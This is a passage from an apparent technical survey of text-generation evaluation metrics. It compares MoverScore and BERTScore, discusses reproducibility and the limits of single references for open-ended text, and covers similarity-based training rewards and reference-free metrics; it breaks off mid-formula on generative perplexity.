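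Where BERTScore uses a single layer, Zhao and colleagues pool the last five layers of a 12-layer BERT. For each of the 768 entries in a token's vector, they take the mean, the minimum and the maximum over the five layers. If an entry has the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the results are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. Joining the three sets gives a vector of 2,304 numbers. All three are power means, a family of averages of the form

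((*z*₁ᵖ + … + *z*ₗᵖ) / *l*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* = 1 gives the ordinary mean and very large positive or negative values of *p* approach the maximum or minimum. On translations, the best single layer varied between languages, and the pooled vectors came close to it each time without any need to choose.

The last component is an encoder further trained on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On translations, the extra training raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.725 to 0.743.

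According to *Moving Other Way* (2022), Yokoi and colleagues consider Euclidean distance unsuitable for word vectors and prefer cosine similarity. *WRDScore* (2024) presents a later metric of the same type that also uses cosine, and describes MoverScore's vectors as not normalised. However, Zhang and colleagues examined MoverScore's released code and report that it scales the vectors to length 1. If so, the Euclidean distance is √(2(1 − cos)), and a token's nearest partner is the same by either measure. In the example above, the optimal plan is also the same.

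### Moving whole sentences

If an n-gram is as long as the text, each text becomes a single vector and no transport plan is needed. Zhao and colleagues call the distance between the two vectors Sentence Mover's Distance. It did worse than moving words, with an average correlation on translations of 0.667 compared with 0.743, and they suspect that a single vector loses important information.

*Sentence Mover's Similarity* (Clark, Celikyilmaz and Smith, 2019) adapts the shipping plan to longer texts by moving sentences instead of words. Each sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors, and its weight is its share of the text's words. A combined version puts words and sentences into the same plan, so a sentence such as "They have fun" can move to the word "play". The metric converts the distance *d* into a similarity, e^(−*d*), which is 1 for identical texts.

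They tested the metrics on machine summaries of news articles, averaging 3.4 sentences, and on tenth-graders' exam essays, averaging 7.5. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores. The embedding-based metrics use vectors from ELMo, a contextual encoder older than BERT. ROUGE-L is the version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Metric | Summaries | Essays |
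|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.117 | 0.441 |
| Moving words | 0.160 | 0.443 |
| Moving sentences | 0.253 | 0.451 |
| Moving both | 0.204 | 0.490 |

On the summaries, moving sentences gave a correlation of 0.253, which is more than double ROUGE-L's but still low. On the essays, only the combined version was significantly better than ROUGE-L. The essays are the closest to free writing of any texts in these tests, but they answered a set question about a reading passage, and the graders had the reference essay available while marking. The marks therefore probably depended partly on resemblance to the reference.

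Clark and colleagues also rearranged the clauses of a human summary. ROUGE-L fell by 20% and the mover scores did not change. When they repeated phrases instead, the score for moving sentences fell by 11% and the score for moving words by only 1%. Sentence order has no effect if the encoder processes each sentence separately, as it did here, so shuffling a story's sentences would not change its score. The metrics can also miss factual errors. One machine summary said that six police officers were suspended with pay, but the reference said without pay. All three mover metrics placed the summary in their top quarter, while people gave it 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

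### Is BERTScore a special case?

BERTScore matches each token to a single partner without dividing its weight, but several tokens can have the same partner. In the example, "cried" and "quietly" both have "wept" as their best match, so recall counts "wept" twice. The matching is therefore hard but not "one-to-one", as Zhao and colleagues describe it when they contrast it with MoverScore's soft, "many-to-one" alignments. Later papers often repeat this contrast. In MoverScore, a token can divide its weight among several partners, as the candidate's "She" does between "She" and "quietly", and every token on the other side has to receive its exact share.

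The paper also states, in Proposition 1, that BERTScore's precision or recall can be written as a "non-optimized" mover distance with a uniform flow. For recall, the proof fixes the flow in advance so that the same amount flows from each reference token to its most similar candidate token and none flows to any other. The cost of each route is the idf-weighted similarity, scaled so that the total equals BERTScore's recall.

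The proposition is correct as algebra but weaker than it may seem. Its "costs" are similarities, so a higher total is better, and its flow doesn't have to satisfy the constraint on what each candidate token receives. The proposition puts both metrics into one notation, but it doesn't make BERTScore a distance. The lower bounds of Kusner and colleagues give a closer connection, because they show which constraint each half of BERTScore leaves out.

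### Results on four tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared MoverScore with human ratings of translations, summaries, dialogue and captions. The table gives some of their results for the version that moves single words and uses the encoder with extra training. The trained metrics learned from human judgements or other labelled data for their task.

| Task and rating | Older metric | BERTScore | MoverScore | Trained metric |
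|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations into English, 7 languages | METEOR++ 0.610 | 0.719 | 0.743 | RUSE 0.685 |
| Summaries (2008), overall response | ROUGE-1 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.736 | S³ 0.715 |
| Summaries (2009), content covered | ROUGE-1 0.808 | 0.823 | 0.831 | S³ 0.842 |
| BAGEL dialogue, quality | METEOR 0.116 | 0.178 | 0.158 | none |
| SFHOTEL dialogue, quality | METEOR 0.082 | 0.118 | 0.183 | none |
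| COCO captions, at least as good as human | SPICE 0.759 | 0.809 | 0.813 | LEIC 0.939 |

The dialogue figures are Spearman correlations and the rest are Pearson. All are computed from scores for single texts except the caption figures, which are computed from the average scores of twelve systems.

On translations, MoverScore did better than RUSE and led BERTScore by 0.024. On the summaries, it led BERTScore by 0.008 to 0.015. The caption result is effectively a tie, since a difference of 0.004 is too small to matter with twelve systems. BERTScore's caption figure is for recall with a smaller encoder than its default. With RoBERTa-large, recall reached 0.888 (see the previous section), well above MoverScore.

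The dialogue systems in these tests turn a structured record, such as a hotel's name and price range, into a sentence. No metric correlated even moderately with the ratings, and the highest correlation for any version and criterion was 0.298. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the encoders represent names and numbers poorly. The record determines what each reply should say, so the content varies far less than in casual conversation or fiction. The experiments included no stories or continuations.

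### Greedy or optimal matching

MoverScore differs from BERTScore in its encoder, pooling, weights and matching, so the table can't show which of these differences helped. Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment to isolate the matching, on translations from four languages with vectors from BERT's ninth layer. MoverScore's matching did better than greedy precision, at least as well as greedy recall, and about as well as F1. For example, it scored 0.651 against F1's 0.655 for Czech, and 0.686 against 0.681 for German.

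Zhang and colleagues replied in an appendix to the BERTScore paper. From MoverScore's code they listed the other changes: the extra training on MultiNLI, the power means, idf values from a larger set of references, separate idf values for the candidates, and the removal of punctuation and of every word fragment but the first. They then applied these changes to both metrics and measured Pearson correlations on the same seven translation tasks. Averaged over the languages, their results come to:

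| Setting | Shipping plan | Greedy F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, equal weights | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| With idf weights | 0.713 | 0.718 |
| With all of MoverScore's changes | 0.737 | 0.739 |

With all the changes in place, greedy matching scored higher than optimal matching for five languages and lower for Turkish and Chinese, by at most 0.009. The changes to the encoder and weights added about 0.02 to greedy matching's score, far more than the choice of matching method did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether optimal matching is better for evaluating generated text.

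Each group was defending its own metric. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) later repeated the comparison in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*. Their result carries extra weight because Eger is one of MoverScore's authors. With the same BERT and no extra training, both metrics averaged 0.718 on the 2017 translations. BERTScore was slightly ahead on the sets from 2015 (0.745 against 0.735), 2016 (0.689 against 0.685) and 2018 (a Kendall correlation of 0.354 against 0.350). Chen, Belouadi and Eger doubt that the more complicated alignments have a critical effect.

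Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the full plan adds so little because each token's contextual embedding already carries information about the whole sentence, which softens the greedy matches. A simpler explanation is that F1 includes recall, which already falls when a reference token has no good match, as "quietly" does in the example. The classification results of Kusner and colleagues support this second explanation. Their Word2Vec vectors carried no information about the sentence, yet combining the two greedy directions still did nearly as well as the full distance.

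### Preprocessing and missing scripts

Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce MoverScore's published results. On the 2017 translations, the figures for five of the seven languages matched exactly. They got 0.821 for Finnish instead of the published 0.835, and 0.717 for Latvian instead of 0.746. MoverScore's developers told Chen and colleagues that they had changed the preprocessing for these two languages, which neither the paper nor the code mentions.

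Chen and colleagues reproduced MoverScore's results on summaries, but not those on captions or dialogue. For captions, the published correlation of 0.813 fell to between 0.686 and 0.707, depending on how they combined the references and whether they removed function words. BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.851 in the same test, slightly above the 0.834 its developers had reported. The dialogue correlations were 0.06 lower on average, and the one for quality on SFHOTEL fell from 0.183 to 0.065, below the published figures for BERTScore and METEOR. Zhao and colleagues had not released their scripts for these two tasks, so Chen and colleagues had to write their own and could not rule out having made mistakes. MoverScore's lead on dialogue remains unconfirmed until someone recovers the original settings.

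To see how much such settings matter, Chen and colleagues varied them one at a time:

- **Idf weights.** Turning them off usually changed the correlation on translations by less than 5%, but on one German-to-English set it fell by more than 35%. On that set, taking the weights from randomly chosen text instead of the test set lowered the Kendall correlation from 0.22 to 0.17.
- **Function words.** Removing them mostly made agreement on single translations worse. Across four settings, the correlation typically varied by 2% to 4% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), and by more than 10% for Russian in 2017.
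- **Word fragments.** MoverScore keeps only the first fragment of a word that its tokenizer splits. This turns "smarter" into "smart", but it may also keep the "un" of "unhappy" and drop the rest. The choice mattered most in Turkish and Russian, which build words from many parts.

MoverScore's default treatment of fragments and punctuation was the best for English translations, but for other languages it was the best in only two of 16 cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that Zhao and colleagues may have picked settings that suited the data for English, the only language they reported. Chen and colleagues also found that preprocessing can affect the results more than the choice between greedy matching and a shipping plan. Researchers who report a MoverScore should therefore state the encoder, the source of the idf values and every removal step, since MoverScore has no equivalent of BERTScore's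 settings code.

### Computing cost

For single sentences, finding the best shipping plan takes little of MoverScore's running time. The step has a reputation for being slow because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of distinct words. Grünwald, Leiter and Eger (2022), in *Can we do that simpler?*, timed each step of MoverScore on translations. Computing the BERT vectors took about 285 milliseconds per sentence, and finding the plan took 5.6 milliseconds, or 2% of the total.

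Approximations that need less computation therefore saved almost nothing overall. They also lowered the average correlation with human ratings. In Grünwald and colleagues' tests, comparing only the average vectors of the two texts lowered it from 0.54 to 0.43, and dropping one set of constraints lowered it to 0.39. The second drop is surprisingly large, because greedy matching in one direction was never more than 0.035 behind the full plan in Zhao and colleagues' own test. Details of the implementation may be partly responsible. On translations from 2021, dropping the constraints improved the correlation.

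A smaller encoder saves much more time. With TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, MoverScore and two similar metrics ran about five times as fast on an ordinary processor and kept an average of 97% of their agreement with human ratings. MoverScore's agreement improved slightly. All of these timings come from single sentences, and on a text of several hundred words, computing the plan would take a larger share of the total time.

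## When one reference stands for many good answers

BERTScore and MoverScore match tokens differently, but both treat distance from a human reference as a loss of quality. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of how researchers validate metrics, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) find that the traditional approach generally makes the same assumption. The assumption holds only if the reference is good and other good answers resemble it. Both conditions usually hold in translation. But good stories need not resemble one another, and models now sometimes write better answers than the person who supplied the reference.

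### A wrong ending that beats a good one

Suppose a story prompt reads: "Mara had never learned to swim. At midnight the ferry began to sink." The one human ending in the dataset is "She could not swim, so she clung to a floating door until morning." Two systems offer these endings:

- "She could swim, so she held on to a floating door until dawn."
- "The cook pushed her into an empty soup pot and told her to paddle."

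The ending with the door contradicts the prompt and makes little sense, since someone who can swim has less need of a door. It still shares 10 of the reference's 13 words. The ending with the soup pot is consistent and livelier, but it shares only the word "to".

Embeddings don't help here, because they also match "held on" with "clung" and "dawn" with "morning". Only the reference's "not" has no close match. With invented similarities of 0.6 for "not" and 0.9 for everything else, BERTScore's precision is 0.90, its recall 0.88 and its F1 0.89. The soup-pot ending would score far lower, because few of its words have a close match. MoverScore would apply a small penalty for the missing "not" and a much larger one for moving nearly every word of the soup-pot ending.

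Real datasets contain similar cases. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, one speaker suggests seeing a film. The human reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they share no words and have opposite meanings.

### What extra references repair

The usual remedy is to collect several references and score the candidate against the closest one. If another writer had also put Mara in a piece of kitchen equipment, the soup-pot ending would score well. BLEU can credit a single candidate for word sequences that match different references.

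A handful of references can be plenty for one task and almost useless for another, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose any one reference has a 30% chance of resembling a given good candidate, as might happen in translation. With five independent references, the candidate has an 83% chance of resembling at least one of them (1 − 0.7⁵). If the chance per reference is 1%, as it might be for a story, five references raise it to only 4.9%, and it takes 69 to reach a 50% chance.

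Extra references also don't correct the score of the ending with the door. When a metric keeps only the best match, adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it, so a faulty near-copy keeps its high score.

Evidence that multiple references help is mixed. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* cites work by Galley and colleagues on Twitter conversations, in which standard BLEU did not correlate strongly with human ratings even with several references. A variant called deltaBLEU, which also uses human ratings of the references, had a weak to moderate correlation. But rating every reference is expensive and removes much of the saving an automatic metric is supposed to bring.

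*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) got better results with references written by language models. It used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for one. With five references, BLEU scored the user's preferred answer higher 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's preference 65.1% of the time, and a large reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) matched it 77.6% of the time.

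The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, but one from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than the length rule. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, gave 69.5%.

These results are better than the story example would suggest, probably because many Chatbot Arena prompts restrict the answer. In one, the user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. BLEU gives the better answer a higher score because it has the right headings and the figure 6.1 billion. Oddly, when Chang and colleagues split a larger sample by type of prompt, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different. "Writing" is a broad category, though, so the result doesn't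 show that BLEU gives better stories higher scores.

### Dialogue, stories and long answers

The 2016 dialogue study is the oldest of the main tests of paired-reference metrics on open-ended text. In it, 25 volunteers from a computer science department rated replies to 20 Twitter conversations and 20 Ubuntu technical support conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. Each conversation had five replies: one written by a human annotator, one drawn at random from the dataset, and three chosen or generated by dialogue systems. The researchers dropped two raters who agreed too little with the others.

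On Twitter, the three embedding metrics had Spearman correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 with the ratings, compared with 0.36 for BLEU computed on sequences of up to two words. On Ubuntu, the embedding metrics' correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.09. One of these metrics, greedy matching, pairs words much as BERTScore does, but uses a fixed vector for each word. Ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95, so noisy ratings can't explain the result.

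When someone wrote "never felt more sad than i am now" and offered to explain, a human replied that they had all day to listen. The metrics gave a high score to "i know, i 'm just so happy for you", perhaps because "happy" is close to the "welcome" in the reference. The same metrics showed statistically significant differences between dialogue systems, and a researcher who saw only those differences could easily have mistaken them for differences in quality.

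*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on stories, this time with contextual embeddings. Five systems, the newest based on GPT-2, each generated 200 short stories of about 40 words and 200 longer ones of about 230. Five crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5, deducting points for repetition, unrelated events, contradictions and chaotic scenes. They also rated the human story and a deliberately damaged one. Guan and colleagues rejected a worker's set of ratings if the human story got less than 4 or the damaged one more than 2. This removed 39% of the sets for short stories and 75% for longer ones.

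The table gives Pearson correlations with the average ratings of single stories:

| Metric | Short stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.024 | −0.054 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.154 | 0.086 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.084 | −0.022 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.127 | 0.033 |
| MoverScore | 0.129 | −0.059 |
| BLEURT | 0.316 | 0.174 |

Even on the short stories, BERTScore's F1 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings (0.127 squared). The raters could see the human story but still did not favour stories that resembled it. BLEURT also uses a reference, but its developers trained it on human ratings, and Guan and colleagues trained it further on ratings of stories. Its better result suggests that a reference can help a metric that has learned which differences matter.

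Precision did better than recall here, the reverse of the result on image captions. This makes sense, because a story can be just as good without what another writer put in.

Averaging over many stories didn't make BERTScore reliable either. Guan and colleagues compared groups of 200 stories and found that a small, statistically insignificant gain in BERTScore could accompany a significant drop in human ratings. The raters mostly penalised blunders that current models seldom make, so the study can't show how the metrics would rank two competent stories. That is a harder task, though, and these results give no reason to expect the metrics to do better at it.

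In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between two paragraph-length answers to questions from Reddit. They added judgements from two earlier projects, OpenAI's WebGPT and a study by Krishna and colleagues, for a total of 3,478 comparisons. The table shows how often BERTScore chose the answer that people preferred, and how often a rule that always chooses the longer answer did.

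| Judgements | BERTScore | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 57% | 68% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 57% | 52% |
| WebGPT, model against model | 51% | 57% |
| Krishna, human against model | 46% | 61% |
| Krishna, model against model | 61% | 48% |

Guessing would be right half the time. People agreed with one another in about 80% of the expert comparisons and 73% of the WebGPT comparisons, so there was plenty of room for a better metric. BERTScore beat the length rule on two of the five sets and did worse than guessing on one.

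The experts also preferred GPT-3's answer to a highly upvoted human answer in 62% of comparisons, though on history questions they chose the human answer 76% of the time. A paired-reference metric penalises a model's answer for differing from the reference, even when the model's answer is better. This seems to have happened in a study of news summaries cited by Oliva and colleagues, where people preferred GPT-3's summaries and reference-based scores correlated negatively with their preferences.

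### When the reference settles the content

The same metric can work well when the question has a definite answer. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had seven language models answer questions from several datasets and had people rate the answers for correctness and informativeness. The datasets included WikiEval, which has factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, and ANTIQUE, which has questions from Yahoo! Answers, many asking for reasons, advice or experiences.

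BERTScore's Spearman correlation with the ratings was between 0.45 and 0.75 for each model's answers on WikiEval, but between −0.10 and 0.26 on ANTIQUE. Overall, it was 0.56 on WikiEval and −0.24 on ANTIQUE. The overall ANTIQUE figure is lower than the figure for any single model, so it can't be a simple average. If it comes from pooling all the answers, BERTScore probably gave higher scores to the models that people rated lower.

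A GPT-4 judge reached 0.85 on ANTIQUE with detailed instructions but only 0.49 on WikiEval, 0.07 below BERTScore. BERTScore, which takes much less compute, was therefore at least as good for factual questions with a good reference. WikiEval had only 50 questions, though, so the gap is not decisive. Raters saw the reference answer, which may have helped BERTScore, yet it still did poorly on ANTIQUE.

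A definite answer doesn't make BERTScore reliable if the researcher uses the score badly. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used BERTScore to judge whether an answer is right. "Open" means the questions can be about any subject, but the answers are short facts, such as "Tulsa, Oklahoma". They put the question in front of both the reference and the candidate, and counted the candidate as correct if BERTScore was at least 0.5, which they considered the most natural threshold.

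On Natural Questions, one of the two question sets, this test agreed with human judgements for 67.5% to 76.0% of answers, depending on the system. A simpler check, whether the text contained the reference answer (or, for one older system, matched it exactly), agreed for 80.3% to 89.7%. A second human annotator agreed for over 95%.

Human annotators judged 73.0% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers, 78.8% of ChatGPT-4's and 79.9% of Bing Chat's to be correct. A test that passed every answer would therefore have agreed with the annotators more often than the BERTScore test, which agreed on only 72.8%, 76.0% and 67.5%. A BERTScore of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, since the range varies with the settings. Both texts also repeat the question, so right and wrong answers share many of the same words. Wang and colleagues could have chosen a threshold from a sample of human judgements, but a single threshold would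 still have to suit both short and long answers.

Oliva and colleagues find such changes between tasks throughout the literature. Correlations depend on the dataset, the quality of the references, the expertise of the raters and the aspect of quality they rate. In one study of news summaries, replacing the dataset's references with summaries by freelance writers improved ROUGE's correlation with faithfulness ratings. Metrics also tend to identify bad systems more reliably than they separate decent systems from good ones, so old validations become less reassuring as models improve. Oliva and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose metrics for the task at hand rather than look for one that works everywhere.

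Personalised rewriting is a useful test because it has both a fixed and a subjective part. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, had models rewrite a source text in the style of a sample by someone else. Three people rated each rewrite for style, invented facts, content leaked from the style sample, and usability. The dataset has 10,038 items in ten languages, with two rewrites each. The metrics use the source text or the style sample as the reference, not a human answer, but the results still show which qualities similarity can measure.

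Similarity to the source tracked factual accuracy almost as well as the strongest LLM judges did. People found more invented content in rewrites that were further from their source according to LaBSE, a multilingual encoder that produces one vector per text (a Spearman correlation of 0.41). Counting the character edits between the two texts also gave 0.41, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.5 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.8. On style, LaBSE's correlation was only 0.07. GPT-5.5 did no better, but the open-weight judge Gemma 4 31B reached 0.38.

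Jangra and de Wynter argue that such correlations understate what the simpler metrics can do. For each language and quality, they trained a regression model to predict the human rating from a metric's score. They then converted the model's error on new items to a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rating and 1 is as good as a typical single rater. On style, LaBSE and a count of verbatim overlap each reached 0.43, higher than any LLM judge, and all the metrics combined reached 0.78.

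This is a valid argument for keeping metrics that take little compute, but it requires dropping the assumption that more similar means better. LaBSE's correlation with style was positive in most languages and strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese, so the average was near zero. The regression could use both patterns because it was fitted to human ratings in each language. Without those ratings, a researcher wouldn't know whether a higher LaBSE score was good or bad.

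### Similarity as a training reward

Some researchers have gone beyond measuring similarity to a reference and trained models to increase it. Two studies from 2025 used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The strength of the push for answer *i* depends on

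*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Subtracting the mean in this formula cancels out BERTScore's high baseline, but the division enlarges tiny differences. Four answers with scores of 0.850, 0.852, 0.854 and 0.856 get exactly the same values of *A* as four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The training signal therefore depends on how well the metric ranks answers to one prompt, which is where paired-reference metrics are weakest on open-ended text.

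Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on explanations, instructions and other long answers. One of their rewards was PrefBERT, a small model that also reads the reference but has learned from about 19,000 rated answers how good a candidate is. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5:

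| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Direct imitation of the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

GPT-4 rated both models' answers lower after they were trained for a higher BERTScore. For the smaller model, the share of answers rated 4 or above fell from 39% to 6.5%. GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher ratings, so length may account for part of the gap, but Li and colleagues report that people also preferred answers from models trained with PrefBERT to those from models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore.

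Chang and colleagues had much more success using plain BLEU as the reward. They trained on 5,000 difficult prompts from a pool of mostly writing tasks. Their Qwen2.5-7B model's average score on four tests of instruction following rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a reward model, while random rewards gave only 35.3. Human evaluators judged the BLEU-trained model's answers about as good as those of the model trained with a reward model, and BLEU takes far less compute to run.

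The references may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions well, and their references included Reddit comments and answers from an older OpenAI model. Training the 3B model to imitate those references directly lowered its rating by a full point, so the references were probably worse than what the model could already write. Chang and colleagues started with a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and imitating their references raised its score from 34.3 to 40.0. Rewarding similarity seems to help while the references are better than the model's own answers and to hurt once they aren't. The studies also used different metrics and prompts, so this explanation needs a direct test. Neither study tested fiction separately.

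More recent work avoids the problem by using no references. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to the same prompt against written criteria in repeated tournaments, then turns the results into rewards. On Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, this method scored 4.52 points higher than the best alternative reward design tested.

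## Scoring text without any human text

A metric without a reference can't penalize a story for differing from one human writer's version. It also saves money, since references are expensive, and for dialogue replies they aren't simple to create, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. But the score must still be based on something, such as the prompt, examples of damaged stories or a language model's probabilities. Each of these lets some kind of bad text score well, and that text is usually easy to produce.

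### Similarity to the prompt

One simple design compares the continuation with its prompt. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) defines "coherence" as the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two texts, computed with SimCSE, an encoder that produces one vector for a whole passage. A continuation that copies the prompt word for word gets the maximum score of 1. Human continuations averaged 0.644, presumably because people move on to something new when they continue a text.

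Repetition also raises the score. Su and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 further on Wikipedia, gave it 32 tokens of an article and had it write 128 more. In the table, diversity is the product of the shares of distinct word pairs, triples and quadruples, so a text stuck in a loop has a diversity near 0. Contrastive search, a decoding method Su and colleagues proposed, penalises tokens whose vectors resemble those of earlier tokens.

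| Continuation | Coherence | Diversity | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.587 | 0.04 | 7.32 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.577 | 0.94 | 49.71 |
| Contrastive search | 0.599 | 0.24 | 9.90 |
| Human | 0.644 | 0.95 | 24.01 |

Greedy decoding produced mostly loops but scored higher on coherence than nucleus sampling. In one example prompt, a reviewer called Buchanan criticised a video game's controls. Beam search repeated one complaint about the graphics to the end of the text and scored 0.605. Nucleus sampling contradicted the prompt by writing that Buchanan was pleased with the game, and scored 0.597. Both texts are about reviewing a game, which is enough for a high similarity.

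The score still has some value. Su and colleagues also had people rate the coherence of text from six systems built on the small GPT-2, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the systems' average ratings and average scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The main exception is the contrastive search in the table, which has a higher score than nucleus sampling but a lower human rating (2.78 against 2.92). It is also by far the most repetitive of the six. Reporting diversity next to coherence, as Su and colleagues did, exposes such repetition, but a continuation that restated the prompt in different words would probably pass both checks.

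### Distance from the source

A translation's source is a better standard of comparison than a story's prompt because it determines nearly everything the translation should say. Zhao, Glavaš and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop MoverScore, used its distance measure to compare source sentences with their translations in *On the Limitations of Cross-lingual Encoders as Exposed by Reference-Free Machine Translation* (2020). Their encoder, multilingual BERT, had learned from separate texts in more than 100 languages rather than from translations, so its vectors for a word and its translation can be far apart. To bring them closer, the team learned a linear map from matched pairs of words.

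Here the low-effort text is a word-for-word translation. One of the researchers translated 50 German sentences this way, producing English such as "Putin lashed out and accused Ankara, Russia in the back fallen to be." The metrics strongly favoured these versions over good human translations. They gave the human translations better scores than random shuffles of the same words, so they were somewhat sensitive to word order, but they barely distinguished English word order from German.

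The team repeated the test on a larger scale, producing the literal translations by looking up each word separately in Google Translate. For Czech, the mover distance without the map favoured the literal version over the human one 61.8% of the time. The map reduced this to 44.6%, and adding a GPT score for how natural the English was reduced it to 7.3%.

The map and the language model also improved agreement with human judgments. On individual translations into English from seven languages, the Pearson correlation was 0.340 for a plain version of the mover distance, 0.450 for the best version with the map, and 0.538 once GPT was added. BLEU, which had a human reference for each sentence, reached 0.481, but a reference-based metric that counts matching runs of characters still scored higher than all of these, at 0.579.

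### Classifiers trained on damaged stories

A story has no source text, but a classifier can learn from examples what a bad story looks like. In *UNION*, Guan and Huang (2020) collected 381 machine-written stories that made no sense and sorted their faults into repeated plots, poor coherence, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. They then damaged human stories in similar ways by repeating phrases or sentences, replacing keywords with their opposites or with unrelated words, reordering sentences, and adding or removing "not". Half of the damaged stories had one kind of damage and the rest had two to four. A BERT model learned to tell the damaged stories from the originals and to restore the original wording. UNION's score is the model's estimated probability that a person wrote the story.

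In one example, the prompt is "Jack was at the bar", and the human writer has Jack find a lost phone. A sensible machine-written story about Jack's drinking problem got 1.00 from UNION, but MoverScore gave it 0.27 because it has nothing to do with phones. A muddled story, in which the bartender tells Jack to leave and Jack then starts drinking, got 0.00 from UNION and 0.35 from MoverScore.

On five-sentence stories, UNION's Spearman correlation with human judgements was 0.460, compared with 0.154 for MoverScore. On stories of about 200 words, it was 0.449, compared with 0.145. But Guan and Huang had trained these versions of UNION on human stories from the same collections. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, the correlations fell to 0.250 for the short stories and 0.294 for the longer ones.

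UNION mainly detects the kinds of damage in its training data. Removing the repetition examples from that data lowered its Pearson correlation from 0.694 to 0.474 on a set containing repetitive stories, but raised it slightly on a set containing poorly connected stories. Training also gives every undamaged human story the same label, whether gripping or dull, so safe, predictable prose with none of the planted faults should score about as well as a fine story. The test stories had much the same obvious faults as those in *OpenMEVA*, so these correlations don't show how UNION would rank two sound stories either.

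### Filling in the blanks

CTRLEval needs no training on stories. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, built it for texts that must continue a prompt and also have a given topic or sentiment. It uses PEGASUS, a language model trained to write sentences missing from a passage. To measure coherence, the metric hides each sentence in turn and computes the probability that PEGASUS assigns to it, given the rest:

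coherence = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ log *P*(sentence *j* | all the other sentences)

The weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for sentences that contain a rare word. A second score, consistency, combines the probability of the text given the prompt with the probability of the prompt given the text. For sentiment, the metric adds a phrase such as "It was" to the text and compares the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word.

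On the texts with a set sentiment, the coherence score had a Spearman correlation of 0.421 with human ratings, only slightly above the 0.386 for PEGASUS's plain perplexity. The coherence score's more elaborate design helped more on the texts with a set topic, where it reached 0.225 against 0.131 for perplexity. UNION's correlations were 0.257 on the sentiment texts and 0.130 on the topic texts, which further suggests that it depends on its training data.

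Repeating a sentence should be an easy way to get a high score with this formula. If a text consists of the same sentence five times, the four visible copies make the hidden one easy to predict. Restating the prompt should raise the consistency score for the same reason.

### Predictable text and generative perplexity

Generative perplexity reduces the idea to its simplest form. A fixed language model, the scorer, reads the generated text and gives each token *x*ᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it:

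generative perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁))

If the scorer gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if each token had been chosen from 2.8 equally likely ones. Here a fixed scorer predicts text written by the model under test, whereas ordinary perplexity, a standard measure of progress in language models, measures how well the model under test predicts human text.

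Generative perplexity has become the standard measure for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. The exact probability such a model assigns to a human text is generally too hard to compute, so researchers sample from the model and score the samples, usually with GPT-2 Large.

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, split the measure into two parts. If *q* is the distribution of generated text and *p* the scorer's distribution, then

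log(generative perplexity) = KL(*q* ‖ *p*) + *H*(*q*)

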